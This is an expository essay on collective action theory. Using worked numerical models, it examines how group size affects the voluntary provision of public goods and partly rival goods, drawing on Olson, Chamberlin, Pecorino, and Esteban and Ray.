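The political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote in *Type of Goods and Collective Action* (2002) that scholars now speak of public goods and common-pool resources instead of Olson's inclusive and exclusive public goods. A common-pool resource is rival and nonexcludable, like fish in the open sea. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, trace the term to a 1977 paper by Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. They stress that it describes the resource and not the rules for managing it, so a fishery is a common-pool resource whether a village, a ministry or nobody manages it.

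Ostrom separated public goods from common-pool resources because they give rise to different problems. In *How Types of Goods and Property Rights Jointly Affect Collective Action*, Ostrom (2003) observed that difficulty of exclusion, which Olson had used to define public goods, has come to characterise every kind of collective action problem. Free riding threatens all of them. Overuse threatens common-pool resources in particular and can destroy them, whereas nobody can wear out a public good by using it.

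Ostrom's terms fit Olson's well in one respect. The customers willing to pay a high price are like a stock of fish, and each firm is tempted to take more than its share. But fish exist without anyone providing them, while the high price lasts only as long as firms hold back output. Some exclusive goods, such as the computer terminals that Oliver and Marwell imagined, have to be bought before anyone can crowd them. A theory of overuse doesn't address Olson's question of who will pay for such goods. His inclusive goods also aren't quite the same as Ostrom's public goods, which she described as fully joint in consumption, because his category includes the slightly crowded beach.

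### A distinction Olson did not use

After distinguishing the two kinds of good, Olson could have asked whether group size affects them differently, and his own account of inclusive goods gave him the basis for an answer. He had written that the supply of an inclusive good expands automatically when the group grows, and that newcomers can enjoy it with little or no loss to the old members. If so, a newcomer does little to weaken anyone's reason for buying the good, as the example of the rebate at a set rate showed.

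Yet ten pages after distinguishing inclusive from exclusive goods, Olson summarized the disadvantages of large groups for all collective goods, and he still listed first that each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit as the group grows. Oliver and Marwell remarked that he never discussed how jointness would affect his argument about size. Ostrom (1987), in *The Implications of the Logic of Collective Inaction for Administrative Theory*, complained more broadly that he used single terms for several concepts and treated some limited propositions as general.

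Olson did not say why he left the distinction out, but the order of his book suggests one explanation. He introduced the problem of large groups with a competitive industry whose firms cannot keep their price up, and then claimed a "striking parallel" with the same firms' failure to pay for a lobby. The parallel holds for free riding, since a firm can enjoy either benefit without contributing. But the higher price is an exclusive good and the lobby an inclusive one, and the number of firms does not affect each firm's reward in the same way for both. When Olson later separated the two kinds of good, he used the distinction to explain attitudes to newcomers and the amount of bargaining, but did not revise his claim about size. In 1974, Chamberlin adopted Olson's two labels and worked out the effect of group size for each.

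## Chamberlin and McGuire on pure public goods

Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, disputed only one of Olson's claims, that a larger group gets a smaller absolute amount of the good. He worked within Olson's framework, and Olson commented on earlier drafts. Chamberlin found that as a group grows, an income effect may raise total provision, while a congestion effect may lower it if the good is at least partly rival. A pure public good has no congestion, so only the income effect applies.

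McGuire's *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1974) dealt only with pure public goods and reached the same conclusion about total provision. According to Andreoni and McGuire's *Identifying the free riders* (1993), the earlier paper also raised the question of who contributes and who free rides, which becomes important once incomes differ.

Chamberlin and McGuire both assume Cournot behaviour, meaning that each member decides how much to give expecting that the others will not change their contributions in response. Chamberlin explained that this was how he treated Olson's idea of contributions too small to notice. A member supposes that nobody else will notice his gift, but he knows exactly what it buys. Even in a group of thousands, he may give a little if it is worth the cost to him.

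The rest of the set-up is now standard, and *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley 2003) lays it out in full. Each member divides a fixed income between private goods and contributions. Everyone enjoys the sum of all contributions, and each unit costs the same no matter who buys it or how many they buy. This leaves out the start-up cost, which Olson had stressed. Chamberlin defended the omission by arguing that a group's failure to meet such a cost without cooperating does not depend on its size.

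### Reaction curves and the income effect

A reaction curve shows how much one member gives for each amount the others might give. Suppose a member has an income of 10 and splits whatever she can spend equally between private goods and the public good, which both cost 1 per unit. If nobody else gives, she gives 5 and keeps 5.

Now suppose the others give 4. She is in nearly the same position as someone with 14 to spend, because she has her own 10 and the use of 4 units that she did not pay for. Cornes and Hartley call this sum her "full income". Half of 14 is 7, so she gives 3 to bring the public good up to 7 and keeps 7 for herself. Her contribution has fallen from 5 to 3, and the total has risen from 5 to 7. She stops giving once the others provide 10. If they provide more, she would like to exchange some of it for private goods, but she cannot.

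In Chamberlin's income effect, other members' contributions make a member better off, and she spends part of the gain on the public good and part on private goods. She would reduce her own contribution by the full amount of theirs only if being better off did not make her want more of the public good. Chamberlin classified goods as inferior, normal or superior according to how a member responds to others' contributions, with the case of no income effect on the boundary between inferior and normal.

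| Kind of good | When the others give one unit more, a member | As members join, total provision |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior | cuts back by more than one unit | can fall |
| No income effects | cuts back by exactly one unit | stays the same |
| Normal | cuts back by less than one unit | rises |
| Superior | does not cut back, or gives more | rises in proportion to the group, or takes all its resources |

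Chamberlin set superior goods aside because he thought such behaviour highly unlikely. He also warned that the same good may be normal for one person and inferior for another, and that its class may change as a person gets more of it.

He pointed out that Olson ignored income effects in his book and so considered only the case in which a member cuts back by exactly as much as the others add, leaving the total unchanged. (Olson treated income effects more fully in a 1966 article on alliances, written with Richard Zeckhauser.) If every member wants exactly 5 units, however well off she is, one member alone buys 5 units and a hundred members buy 5 between them. So even on Olson's assumption, total provision of a pure public good does not fall as the group grows. The property owners in the earlier example, who wanted a rebate at a set rate, bought 5 steps whether there were ten of them or a hundred.

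Firms that lobby for a tariff come close to this case. A firm that cares only about profit lobbies until the last dollar it spends brings back just a dollar, and the money it has already gained from other firms' lobbying does not change that calculation.

The total can fall as the group grows if the good is inferior. Suppose a member wants 7.5 units less a quarter of her full income. With an income of 10, she buys 5 units alone. If members give equally, two provide 4.4 units in total, ten provide 4.1, and the total approaches 4 as more join. But the total does not have to fall, because it is also an equilibrium for one member to buy 5 units and the rest to give nothing. Someone who already enjoys 5 units at no cost wants only 3.75.

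### The equilibrium in numbers

A formula for normal goods shows how far the total rises. Suppose *n* members each have an income *w* and the same tastes, described by the utility function

*y*^(1 − *a*) × *G*^*a*,

where *y* is the member's private consumption, *G* is total provision and both goods cost 1 per unit. With these tastes, a person spends the fraction *a* of her full income on the public good. If the others give *H*, her full income is *w* + *H*, so she brings the total up to

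*G* = *a*(*w* + *H*).

Since all members are alike, the others together give *H* = *G*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Putting this into the equation and solving for *G* gives

*G* = *n* × *a* × *w* / (*n*(1 − *a*) + *a*).

As *n* grows, the lone *a* in the denominator matters less and less, and the total approaches *a* × *w*/(1 − *a*).

The best amount for the group is larger. Another unit is worth *ay*/((1 − *a*)*G*) to each member, measured in private goods, and at the best amount these values add up to the unit's cost of 1. The members' combined income, *n* × *w*, pays for both the private goods and the public good, so the best amount is *a* × *n* × *w*, or the fraction *a* of the group's income.

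With *a* = 0.5 and *w* = 10, the results are:

| Members | Total provision | Contribution per member | Best amount | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 50 | 40.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 0.099 | 500 | 490.1 |

As the group grows, total provision rises, each member's contribution falls, and the shortfall widens. Members of a larger group are still better off. A person alone has 5 units of each good, while each member of a group of a hundred has 9.9 units of private goods and the use of 9.9 units of the public good.

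The total has a ceiling because a member stops giving once the others provide a certain amount, which Andreoni and McGuire call her "free rider inducing supply". Here it is 10. If the others' contributions reached 10, she would stop, and since everyone is alike, so would everyone else. McGuire and Shrestha (2003), in *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing, And the Equilibrium Provision of Public Goods*, show in a diagram how the total approaches this amount as a group of identical people grows, while each person's contribution shrinks towards zero.

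The total can rise more when people care more about the good. If a person alone would spend a share *a* of her income on it, a group of people like her would provide at most 1/(1 − *a*) times what she would buy alone. That is twice as much when *a* is 0.5, but hardly any more when *a* is small. For example, someone who earns $50,000 and would spend 1% of it on the good buys $500 worth alone. A million people like her would together provide about $505 worth, while the best amount would be $500 million. For most causes that people organise around, the income effect is real but tiny, so the total stays nearly constant as the group grows.

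### Reaching the equilibrium

In Chamberlin's account, members adjust step by step, each responding to what the others last gave. With two members and the same numbers, if one starts by giving 5, the other gives 2.5. The first then cuts back to 3.75, the second goes up to 3.125, and they soon settle near 3.33 each.

Larger groups may not settle so easily. If three members all respond at the same moment, each first gives 5, then gives nothing after seeing 10 from the other two, then gives 5 again after seeing nothing, and so on forever. If they take turns instead, they settle at 2.5 each. Okuguchi (1984), in *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good*, found conditions under which McGuire's model settles, allowing members to have different tastes of a general form. He also showed that total provision rises with the number of members under what he considered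 a reasonable assumption about tastes. The result therefore does not depend on the specific utility function used above.

Andreoni and McGuire prove much the same thing without any particular formula, provided that both the public good and private goods are normal. Suppose that newcomers join and total provision falls. Each earlier contributor then has less of the public good. When both goods are normal, a contributor who chooses less of the public good also chooses less private consumption, so she must be giving more of her income. But if all the earlier contributors are giving more, the total cannot have fallen. It must have risen, or stayed the same if the newcomers give nothing.

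### What remains of Olson's claims

For pure public goods, these theorems refute the claim that total provision falls as a group grows, except when the good is inferior, but they do not refute the claim about the shortfall. They also don't support the claim that large groups provide nothing because of their size, since a group that provides some of a normal good will still provide some after it gains members.

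Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, measure the shortfall against an arrangement the economist Erik Lindahl proposed, in which each member pays a share of the cost that matches how much she values a further unit. At those shares, all members want the same amount. In a group of equals, each pays 1/*n* of the cost and asks for *a* × *n* × *w*, the best amount. As Buchholz and colleagues add copies of a population, voluntary provision approaches a ceiling while the Lindahl amount grows without limit.

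They also ask whether everyone would gain by switching to Lindahl's arrangement. In a pair with unequal incomes, the poorer person may lose, because the richer one has been paying most of the cost. With the tastes in the table, the poorer person gains only if she has more than four ninths of the pair's combined income. But in a population made up of three or more copies of any original group, everyone gains, however unequal the group's incomes, because voluntary provision is so far below the best amount that even people who would pay a larger share prefer Lindahl's arrangement.

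The shortfall does not always widen as the group grows, however. Gaube (2000), in *Group size and free riding when private and public goods are gross substitutes*, proved that a larger group makes free riding worse as long as both goods are normal and people do not buy more of one when the other becomes cheaper. Without the second condition, the result can fail. Suppose people want private goods and the public good in equal amounts, like left and right shoes, and gain nothing from having more of only one. Groups of 1, 2, 10 and 100 then provide the same totals as in the table, from 5 to 9.9, but these are now also the best amounts, because another unit of the public good would leave people with fewer private goods and would be useless without them. It is hard to think of a real public good that people value in this way, so Olson's claim about the shortfall still holds in practice.

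Chamberlin also left open the possibility that large groups tend to want different goods from small ones, so that a small group gets enough of its good while a large group gets too little of another. This resembles Olson's hypothesis that the goods large groups want are expensive. Chamberlin knew of no evidence on the question but thought it deserved more attention.

### Adding members and dividing a fixed wealth

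In the table, each newcomer arrives with an income of 10, so the group of a hundred is a hundred times as rich as the single person. The result changes if the group's total wealth *W* stays fixed and more people share it. Each member then has *W*/*n*, and the same formula becomes

*G* = *a* × *W* / (*n*(1 − *a*) + *a*),

which falls as *n* grows. The next table is a calculation from the same model, again with *a* = 0.5 and now with *W* = 100.

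| Owners | Income of each | Total provision | Best amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 50 |

The good is as nonrival as before and tastes are the same, but total provision now falls by more than four fifths when one person's holdings are divided among ten people.

Both tables follow from an accounting rule that Cornes and Hartley use, which is that total provision equals the contributors' combined income less what they keep for themselves. When *a* is 0.5, each contributor keeps an amount equal to the total *G*. The combined income therefore covers *n* + 1 equal amounts, one for each person's private goods and one for the public good. Ten people with 10 each have 100 to divide into eleven parts, so provision is 9.1. If an eleventh person brings another 10, they divide 110 into twelve parts, and provision rises to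 9.2. If the eleventh person brings nothing and the others share their 100 equally with him, they divide 100 into twelve parts, and provision falls to 8.3.

The right comparison depends on the case. A town that grows because families with ordinary incomes move in resembles the first table. An estate protected by a sea wall resembles the second when it passes from one owner to ten heirs, and the heirs will probably spend less on the wall than the owner did.

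Olson's political examples often involve a division of this kind. When he contrasted a few large producers with many small ones, the firms differed in size as well as number. Concentrated interests may well beat diffuse ones, as he predicted, but because each member of the diffuse group has less at stake, like the property owners who shared a fixed rebate fund. If a diffuse industry gained another thousand firms of the same size, without taking business from the existing firms, it would lobby no less than before.

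### Unequal incomes

Chamberlin's result also raises the question of who pays when members' incomes differ. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that the standard model has exactly one equilibrium under weak assumptions. They also confirmed an earlier result that moving a little money from one contributor to another does not change total provision.

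Suppose two people have the same tastes as before and incomes of 10 each. They provide 6.7 in total and keep 6.7 each. If one hands 2 to the other, the richer person has 12 and contributes 5.3, while the poorer has 8 and contributes 1.3. The total is still 6.7, and each keeps 6.7. A transfer of 5 instead raises the total to 7.5. The poorer person then has only 5, less than the 6.7 a contributor would keep, so she contributes nothing and the richer person provides the 7.5 alone. When tastes are alike, provision tends to be higher if income is more concentrated, which is also why the single owner of all the wealth provided the most in the second table.

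Among people with the same tastes, those who earn less than a cut-off income give nothing, and those who earn more give all their income above it. The cut-off rises as the group grows, because a larger total makes everyone better off and a contributor keeps more for herself. The next table starts with two members, one with an income of 10 and one with 15, then adds copies of the pair.

| Copies of the pair | Each poorer member gives | Each richer member gives | Total provision |
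|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.15 | 14.9 |

The poorer members stop contributing when the total reaches 10, the threshold for their income. The richer members continue to contribute, and the total rises towards a limit of 15. In a society with many income levels, each group stops in turn, starting with the poorest, until only the richest contribute.

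McGuire and Shrestha point out that this outcome depends on every class growing at the same rate. If only one person has an income of 15 while the number of people with 10 grows without limit, the total approaches 10 instead of 15. The richer person pays about half of it, and the many poorer people share the other half. Newcomers below the cut-off don't change the total, but they raise the best amount, so the shortfall grows.

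### Motives the model leaves out

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, treated the prediction that most people stop contributing as the economy grows as evidence against the model, at least as an account of charity, rather than as a discovery about large groups. If people gave only because they wanted the good to exist, the fraction who give should shrink to zero as the economy grows. Yet national surveys at the time found that more than 85% of households gave to charity. Andreoni concluded that a realistic model must include motives for giving besides concern for the total amount provided.

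His objection weakens Chamberlin's prediction of a ceiling on provision more than it weakens the case against Olson. People who each give a fixed sum because they enjoy giving or think it is their duty do not respond to what others give, so the total grows in proportion to the group. In the 1974 model, people behave this way when the good is superior, a case Chamberlin had dismissed as highly unlikely. If some givers are like this, larger groups provide more than Chamberlin's theorem predicts, which is even further from Olson's claim that they provide less in total.

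Other researchers have questioned the assumption that members expect no response from one another. Guttman (1987) allowed for more sophisticated behaviour in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, partly to explain experimental results, and predicted more collective action than the Cournot model does.

Lamprecht (2025), in *Group Size, Kant-Nash Interaction, and Public Goods*, studied communities that mix self-interested members with "Kantians", who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. A Kantian assumes that if she pays for a unit, the others will each pay for one too, so the good seems cheaper to her as the group grows. Lamprecht found that admitting a self-interested newcomer can leave the Kantians worse off, even if the newcomer contributes. A group with Kantian members may therefore have a reason to stay small even though its members don't crowd one another.

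### Population growth and private goods

Pecorino (2009), in *Monopolistic Competition, Growth and Public Good Provision*, found a different way total provision can fall. In his model, group size is the population of a whole economy, and many firms each sell their own variety of private good. A larger population supports more firms and so more varieties. With more varieties to buy, a person values an additional dollar of income more, so she gives up more by contributing it to the public good. Total provision therefore falls as the population grows, although the public good remains fully nonrival.

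In Chamberlin's model, as a group grows and each contribution shrinks, people end up spending almost all their income on the same private goods as before. The value of a further dollar of private spending therefore levels off, and so does total provision of the public good. In Pecorino's model, that value keeps rising, so nothing keeps provision from falling. In *Monopolistic Competition and Public Good Provision with By-Product Firms*, Pecorino (2013) extended the analysis to a wider range of tastes and found that voluntary provision still declines once the population is large enough, and eventually approaches zero.

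In the same paper he described a way around the problem, based on an idea of Olson's. Some organisations sell private goods and spend the profits on a public one. For example, a wildlife charity might sell calendars, and AARP, the American association for older people, sells memberships with discounts and uses the proceeds for lobbying. If the number of these organisations grows in step with the population, provision of the public good rises without limit.

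The negative result depends on how private consumption affects the value of money. Mondal (2013), in *Public Good Provision Under Monopolistic Competition*, built a similar model in which an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people's total consumption of private goods increases. In that model, total provision rises with population, as in Chamberlin's. Either assumption could be reasonable, because a person who moves from a village to a city finds many more things worth buying but may already own most of what she needs. Under either assumption, Pecorino's objection applies to whole societies and much less to the groups Olson usually wrote about, since a trade association that gains fifty members has no noticeable effect on what the shops sell.

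## Goods that are partly rival

James Buchanan wrote in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter published by Econlib, that strictly speaking no good or service is a pure public good, and that even national defence comes only reasonably close. Some goods fall short because users get in one another's way, as drivers do on a busy road. Others combine a nonrival part with a part that members have to divide. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, give the example of a movement for political autonomy. Its supporters may want both a sense of independence, which all of them can have in full, and access to natural resources, which they have to split.

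Since Chamberlin, the usual view has been that Olson's thesis holds for purely private goods but is doubtful for purely public ones. Esteban and Ray observed that this view covers only the two extremes, so they modeled mixed goods, whose benefits are partly public and partly private. Chamberlin and Pecorino studied crowding instead.

### Congestion against income

Chamberlin's congestion effect is the loss to existing members when a newcomer uses some of the good. It works against the income effect, the gain they get from the newcomer's contribution. Which effect is stronger depends partly on the group's existing size.

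In the earlier example, where each member has an income of 10 and would spend half of it on the good if alone, the second member raises total provision by a third, from 5 to 6.7. The eleventh raises it by less than 1%, from 9.09 to 9.17, and the 101st raises it by about 0.01%. If the good is a village library, the second household to join could make the reading room noticeably more crowded and still leave the first with a better library than before. The 101st household adds so little to total provision that even very slight crowding outweighs it.

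Chamberlin concluded that the level of benefits rises with group size for inclusive collective goods and falls for exclusive ones. For an exclusive good, service per member falls, but total provision may still rise. If members have the same tastes and incomes and must divide everything they buy, one person provides 5 units, while a group of a hundred provides 9.9 in total and each member gets 0.099.

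Chamberlin's conclusion does not settle the question for the slightly crowded goods that Olson also counted as inclusive, such as the beach that fifty households share. Whether members get more or less of such a good as the group grows depends on how rival it is, and Chamberlin had no measure of rivalness.

### The crowding exponent

Pecorino (2009), in *Public goods, group size, and the degree of rivalry*, used a simple one. If total provision is *G* and the group has *n* members, each of them enjoys

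*G* / *n*^*b*.

The crowding exponent *b* is 0 for a fully nonrival good, since *n*^0 is 1 and every member enjoys all of *G*. It is 1 for a good that members divide completely, and between 0 and 1 for a partly rival good. If the group doubles while total provision stays the same, each member receives 7% less of the service when *b* is 0.1 and 29% less when *b* is 0.5.

Pecorino proved that for any *b* above zero, however small, service per member tends to zero as the group grows. In a group of *n*, a member who wants one more unit of service for herself has to buy *n*^*b* units of the good, because crowding uses up the rest. That price rises without limit as *n* grows, but her income does not, and as long as she already has some service, there is a limit to what she would give up for more. At any positive level of service, the price therefore eventually exceeds what another unit is worth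 to her, and she cuts back.

This argument does not apply to a pure public good, where *n*^*b* stays at 1 and a unit costs a member of a large group the same as it would cost her alone. It covers most ordinary tastes, but not the case where people want private goods and the service in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, because then no amount of private goods makes up for lost service.

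Pecorino also showed that beyond some critical group size, each additional member lowers the service everyone gets. In his simulations, the critical size was not very large even when *b* was close to zero.

### The size at which service peaks

The critical size can be calculated exactly for the running example. The numbers that follow come from the model, with *a* = 0.5 and *w* = 10, not from measurements of real groups.

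With these tastes, a person spends the same fraction of her full income on the public good whether service is cheap or dear. When crowding doubles the price of service, she buys half as much of it for the same money. Crowding therefore drops out of her decision about how much to give, and total provision is the same as for a pure public good, 10*n*/(*n* + 1), which still rises toward 10. Dividing by *n*^*b* gives service per member:

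10 × *n*^(1 − *b*) / (*n* + 1).

| Members | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.01 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Service is highest when

*n* = (1 − *b*) / *b*.

That is 99 members if *b* is 0.01, and 9 if *b* is 0.1. If *b* is 0.5, the formula gives 1, so service falls as soon as a second person joins.

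The peak comes early because the income effect shrinks faster than crowding as the group grows. A newcomer's net addition to the total, as a percentage, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the group's size, while the crowding he causes falls only in inverse proportion to the size itself. The income effect can therefore outweigh crowding only while the group is small.

The group size at which service peaks depends on tastes. If people readily substitute private goods for the service, they give less as its price rises, and the peak comes at a smaller size. With *b* at 0.1 and an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning that a 1% rise in the price of service leads people to cut their use of it by 2% relative to private goods, service peaks at 4 members instead of 9. With an elasticity of 0.5, people substitute less, and the peak comes at 21 members.

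It matters more how much people care about the good in the first place. For any taste share *a*, the peak is at

*n* = *a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*)),

which is above 1 only if *b* is smaller than *a*. In the running example *a* is 0.5, a very high figure for a public good. The person in the earlier example who earns $50,000 and would spend 1% of it on a cause is more typical. Alone she buys $500 worth, but in a group of a hundred people like her, with *b* at 0.1, each gets only as much service as $319 would buy for one person. For her, service rises at first only if *b* is below 0.01. Firms that lobby purely for profit have no income effect at all, so any crowding puts them on the falling side from the second member on.

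A fall in service may not make members worse off, since they also save money when others contribute. When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, a person alone has 5 units of private goods and 5 of service. In a group of three, she has 7.5 units of private goods and 4.3 of service, which she prefers. She likes a group of three best, and prefers any group of up to eleven to being alone. So a group may have good reason to admit a few contributors even when the good is quite rival.

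### Limits that no group reaches

Pecorino's theorem supports Olson's side. The 1974 results for pure public goods suggest that total provision levels off at a ceiling and that every member of a large group enjoys all of it. With even slight crowding, that picture no longer holds if the group is large enough and the crowding follows Pecorino's formula. If Buchanan was right that no good is perfectly public, one could say that Olson's claim, read as a claim about service, is true of every good.

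But "large enough" can be very large. With *b* at 0.1, the peak comes at nine members, but each member still gets more service than she would alone until the group has about a thousand. Service falls to 1, a fifth of what a single person would buy, only when there are ten billion members, more than the population of the earth. With *b* at 0.01, it would take about 10^30 members to bring service back down to 5. A theorem about what happens as *n* grows without limit is therefore of little use for predicting what a trade association with 200 firms will provide, unless we also know *b* and how much the firms value the good.

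The theorem also does not settle some of Olson's other claims. Total provision rises with group size in every column of the table, even where members divide the good completely, but it can fall when substitution is easy. With an elasticity of 2 and *b* at 0.5, a hundred members provide a total of 1.0, compared with 5 for one person. Although service tends to zero, it never reaches it, so this model does not predict that a large group will provide nothing. That result would require some further obstacle, such as a minimum cost of taking part.

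The shortfall grows with group size in all these cases. In the running example, the group's best total is half its combined income, whatever the value of *b*. For a hundred members with *b* at 0.5, that is 500 units, which would give each member 50 units of service instead of 0.99. The group could therefore do ten times as well as a single person despite crowding, and it does so badly because each member decides alone.

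### Falling cost per user

The same facts look more favourable to large groups when one describes them in terms of cost, as Olson and other older writers did when they spoke of jointness of supply. Oliver and Marwell treat partial jointness as an economy of scale, meaning that the cost of a good rises as more people enjoy it, but less than in proportion. Pecorino's formula can express this too. Giving each of *n* members one unit of service costs *n*^*b*, so the cost per member is *n*^*b*/*n*. With *b* at 0.5, and a cost of $1 to serve one person, the figures are:

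| Members | Cost of one unit of service for everybody | Equal share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 100 | $10 | $0.10 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $0.01 |

A town council would correctly conclude from the last column that growth makes the service cheaper. But a resident deciding alone whether to pay cannot buy a unit of service for herself without buying one for everybody, so she faces the price in the middle column, which rises a hundredfold. Economies of scale help a group that can divide the bill among its members, through taxes or an enforceable agreement. They do not encourage voluntary contributions, which depend on what one person pays for what she herself gets.

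How rival a good is therefore depends on whose costs are counted. Oliver and Marwell counted only the costs to the people who act, so they thought that government policy usually has high jointness. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean up after themselves need not. A good that is highly rival when a group buys it directly may be nearly nonrival when the group asks the state to provide it.

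Oliver and Marwell also dropped the assumption that members are identical. They argued that when a good is partly rival, the effect of group size depends on how quickly cost rises with the number of users and how unequal the members are in what they would contribute. A larger group makes the good more expensive but is also more likely to include someone unusually interested or wealthy. If cost rises only slightly, almost any inequality gives the larger group the advantage, but if it rises steeply, the larger group does worse unless its members are very unequal. They explored this in extensive simulations but published no numbers because they thought real cases differ too much for numbers to be informative.

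A variation on their network fee, with invented numbers, illustrates the principle. Suppose a centre has 10 users, each with a one in 100 chance of being willing to pay the whole fee. The chance that at least one pays is about 10%. The centre then grows to 160 users, who slow one another down, so the price of a given quality of service rises. Each doubling of the price cuts the proportion of willing users to a quarter. If *b* is 0.25, the price doubles, one user in 400 is willing to pay, and the chance that at least one of the 160 does so is about 33%, so the larger centre does better despite the crowding. If *b* is 0.75, the price rises eightfold, only one user in 6,400 is willing, and the chance drops to 2.5%.

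The result also depends on how many users would pay far more than the rest. If there are few of them, so that doubling the price cuts the proportion of willing users to a sixteenth, then even with *b* at 0.25 the centre of 160 has no better chance than the centre of 10. (These figures assume, as Oliver and Marwell's own did, that nobody who is willing to pay waits for somebody else.)

### Roads that are free until they are full

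Pecorino's formula is convenient, but it requires crowding to reduce service by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in membership. When *b* is 0.1, service falls by about a fifth whether the group grows from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

Many real goods become more rival as more people use them at once. A driver on an empty road loses nothing when a second car appears, and very little when the fiftieth does. Once the road is full, each additional car slows all the others, and if traffic starts to stop and go, fewer cars may get through than before. An exponent of 0 fits the empty road and an exponent of 1 or more fits the jam, even though both may occur on the same road, with the same users, some hours apart.

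If a good can serve 100 people without loss, but any larger group has to share what it can do for 100, then with the tastes and incomes of the running example, service per member rises to 9.9 at 100 members, then falls to 5.0 at 200 and 1.0 at 1,000. An economist who studied only groups of up to 100 would conclude that the good was nonrival and predict service of 10 for 1,000 members. One who compared a single user with 1,000 would find a tenfold loss from crowding and calculate that *b* is a third. With that exponent, service would peak at two members and be only 2.1 at 100, but it actually peaks at 100 members, at 9.9.

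The limit result holds for a good like this, but the lesson about small amounts of rivalness does not. Below capacity there is no crowding, so Chamberlin and McGuire's results for pure public goods apply without correction. The important question for a group is whether it is near capacity, which can't be determined from an average degree of rivalness.

Capacity also changes what a contribution is worth. Suppose that each lane of a road carries 1,000 cars an hour. If 2,000 drivers use two lanes, a third lane is worth nothing to any of them. If 4,000 drivers want to use the road in the same hour, a third lane raises each driver's chance of getting through by 25 percentage points, but with 40,000 drivers it raises that chance by only 2.5 points. So nobody has a reason to pay for widening the road before it fills up, and afterwards each driver's reason weakens as more drivers arrive. Better road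 signs help every driver however many there are. The road therefore combines a nonrival good, its signs, with a rival one, its lane space, and a group might maintain good signs but never add a lane.

A fire station becomes rival more gradually. Suppose each house has a fire once in a hundred years and each fire occupies the only engine for two hours. With 1,000 houses, the engine is out for about 20 hours a year, so a household that needs it will almost always find it free. With 100,000 houses, it would be out for 2,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the year. Hundredfold growth from 10 houses to 1,000 therefore barely reduces each household's protection, but the same proportional growth from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces it a great deal.

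Buchanan used fire protection to show that households served by the same station can have different levels of protection because one is nearer to it, which complicates any attempt to measure crowding. In his illustration, the nearer household has a 0.0005 daily chance of serious fire damage and the farther one has a 0.0007 chance. The difference comes from distance, not rivalness, because the nearer household's safety doesn't reduce the farther one's.

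Pecorino's formula assumes that all members get equal service, which can mislead anyone who estimates *b* from averages. Suppose a hundred houses near the station each have a risk of 0.0005, and a hundred more are built on the edge of town, each with a risk of 0.0007. The average risk rises from 0.0005 to 0.0006. Comparing the town before and after would suggest that protection had become crowded, even though the original households are as safe as before.

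## Rising costs, fixed costs and competing groups

Most of the models so far assume that a unit of the good costs the same whoever supplies it and however much they have already supplied. Modest gifts of money fit this assumption fairly well, but time often does not. An activist may give up a television programme to spend one evening handing out leaflets, but by the fifth evening in the same week she may be giving up sleep or wages. Esteban and Ray showed that if such costs rise steeply enough, a larger group can outdo a smaller one even when its members must divide everything they win.

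They also let groups compete. Chamberlin had said in 1974 that theories of collective goods mostly dealt with one group at a time, and that the next step was to study groups working against each other.

### A contest for a prize

Suppose several towns want a new hospital and only one will get it. The residents lobby, each caring only about her own town's bid, and a town's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying effort. A town that supplies 30 of 100 hours of lobbying has a 30% chance of winning.

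Part of the prize may be nonrival within the winning group, like a shorter working day, and part may have to be divided, like water rights. If a group of *n* members wins, each of them gets

*V* = *λ* × *P* + (1 − *λ*) × *M*/*n*,

where *P* is what the nonrival part is worth to each member and *M* is the total value of the part they divide equally. The publicness share *λ* is 1 for a prize that is nonrival within the group and 0 for one that members divide completely. Unlike the crowding exponent *b*, it leaves each member with a fixed minimum however large the group becomes.

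Each member chooses her own effort and takes everyone else's as given. If her group's chance of winning is *p* and all the groups together supply *X* units of effort, one more unit raises that chance by (1 − *p*)/*X*. She therefore stops when

(1 − *p*) × *V* / *X* = her marginal cost of effort.

The elasticity *ε* of that marginal cost is the percentage by which it rises when she increases her effort by 1%. If *ε* is 0, every hour costs her the same. If *ε* is 1, as with a quadratic cost, doubling her effort doubles the cost of a further hour.

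### Ten members against forty

Let a group of 10 compete with a group of 40 for a prize worth 400, which the winners must divide completely. Each member of the small group would get 40, and each member of the large one 10. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the stopping rule implies that the odds of the first group winning are

(*n*₁/*n*₂)^((*ε* − 1)/(*ε* + 1)).

The figures below are calculated from Esteban and Ray's condition, not taken from their published results. The last two columns show a member's expected share of the prize minus the cost of her effort.

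| Cost of *x* units of effort | *ε* | Effort, each of the 10 | Effort, each of the 40 | Small group wins | Large group wins | Net gain, each of the 10 | Net gain, each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 31.4 | 2.0 |
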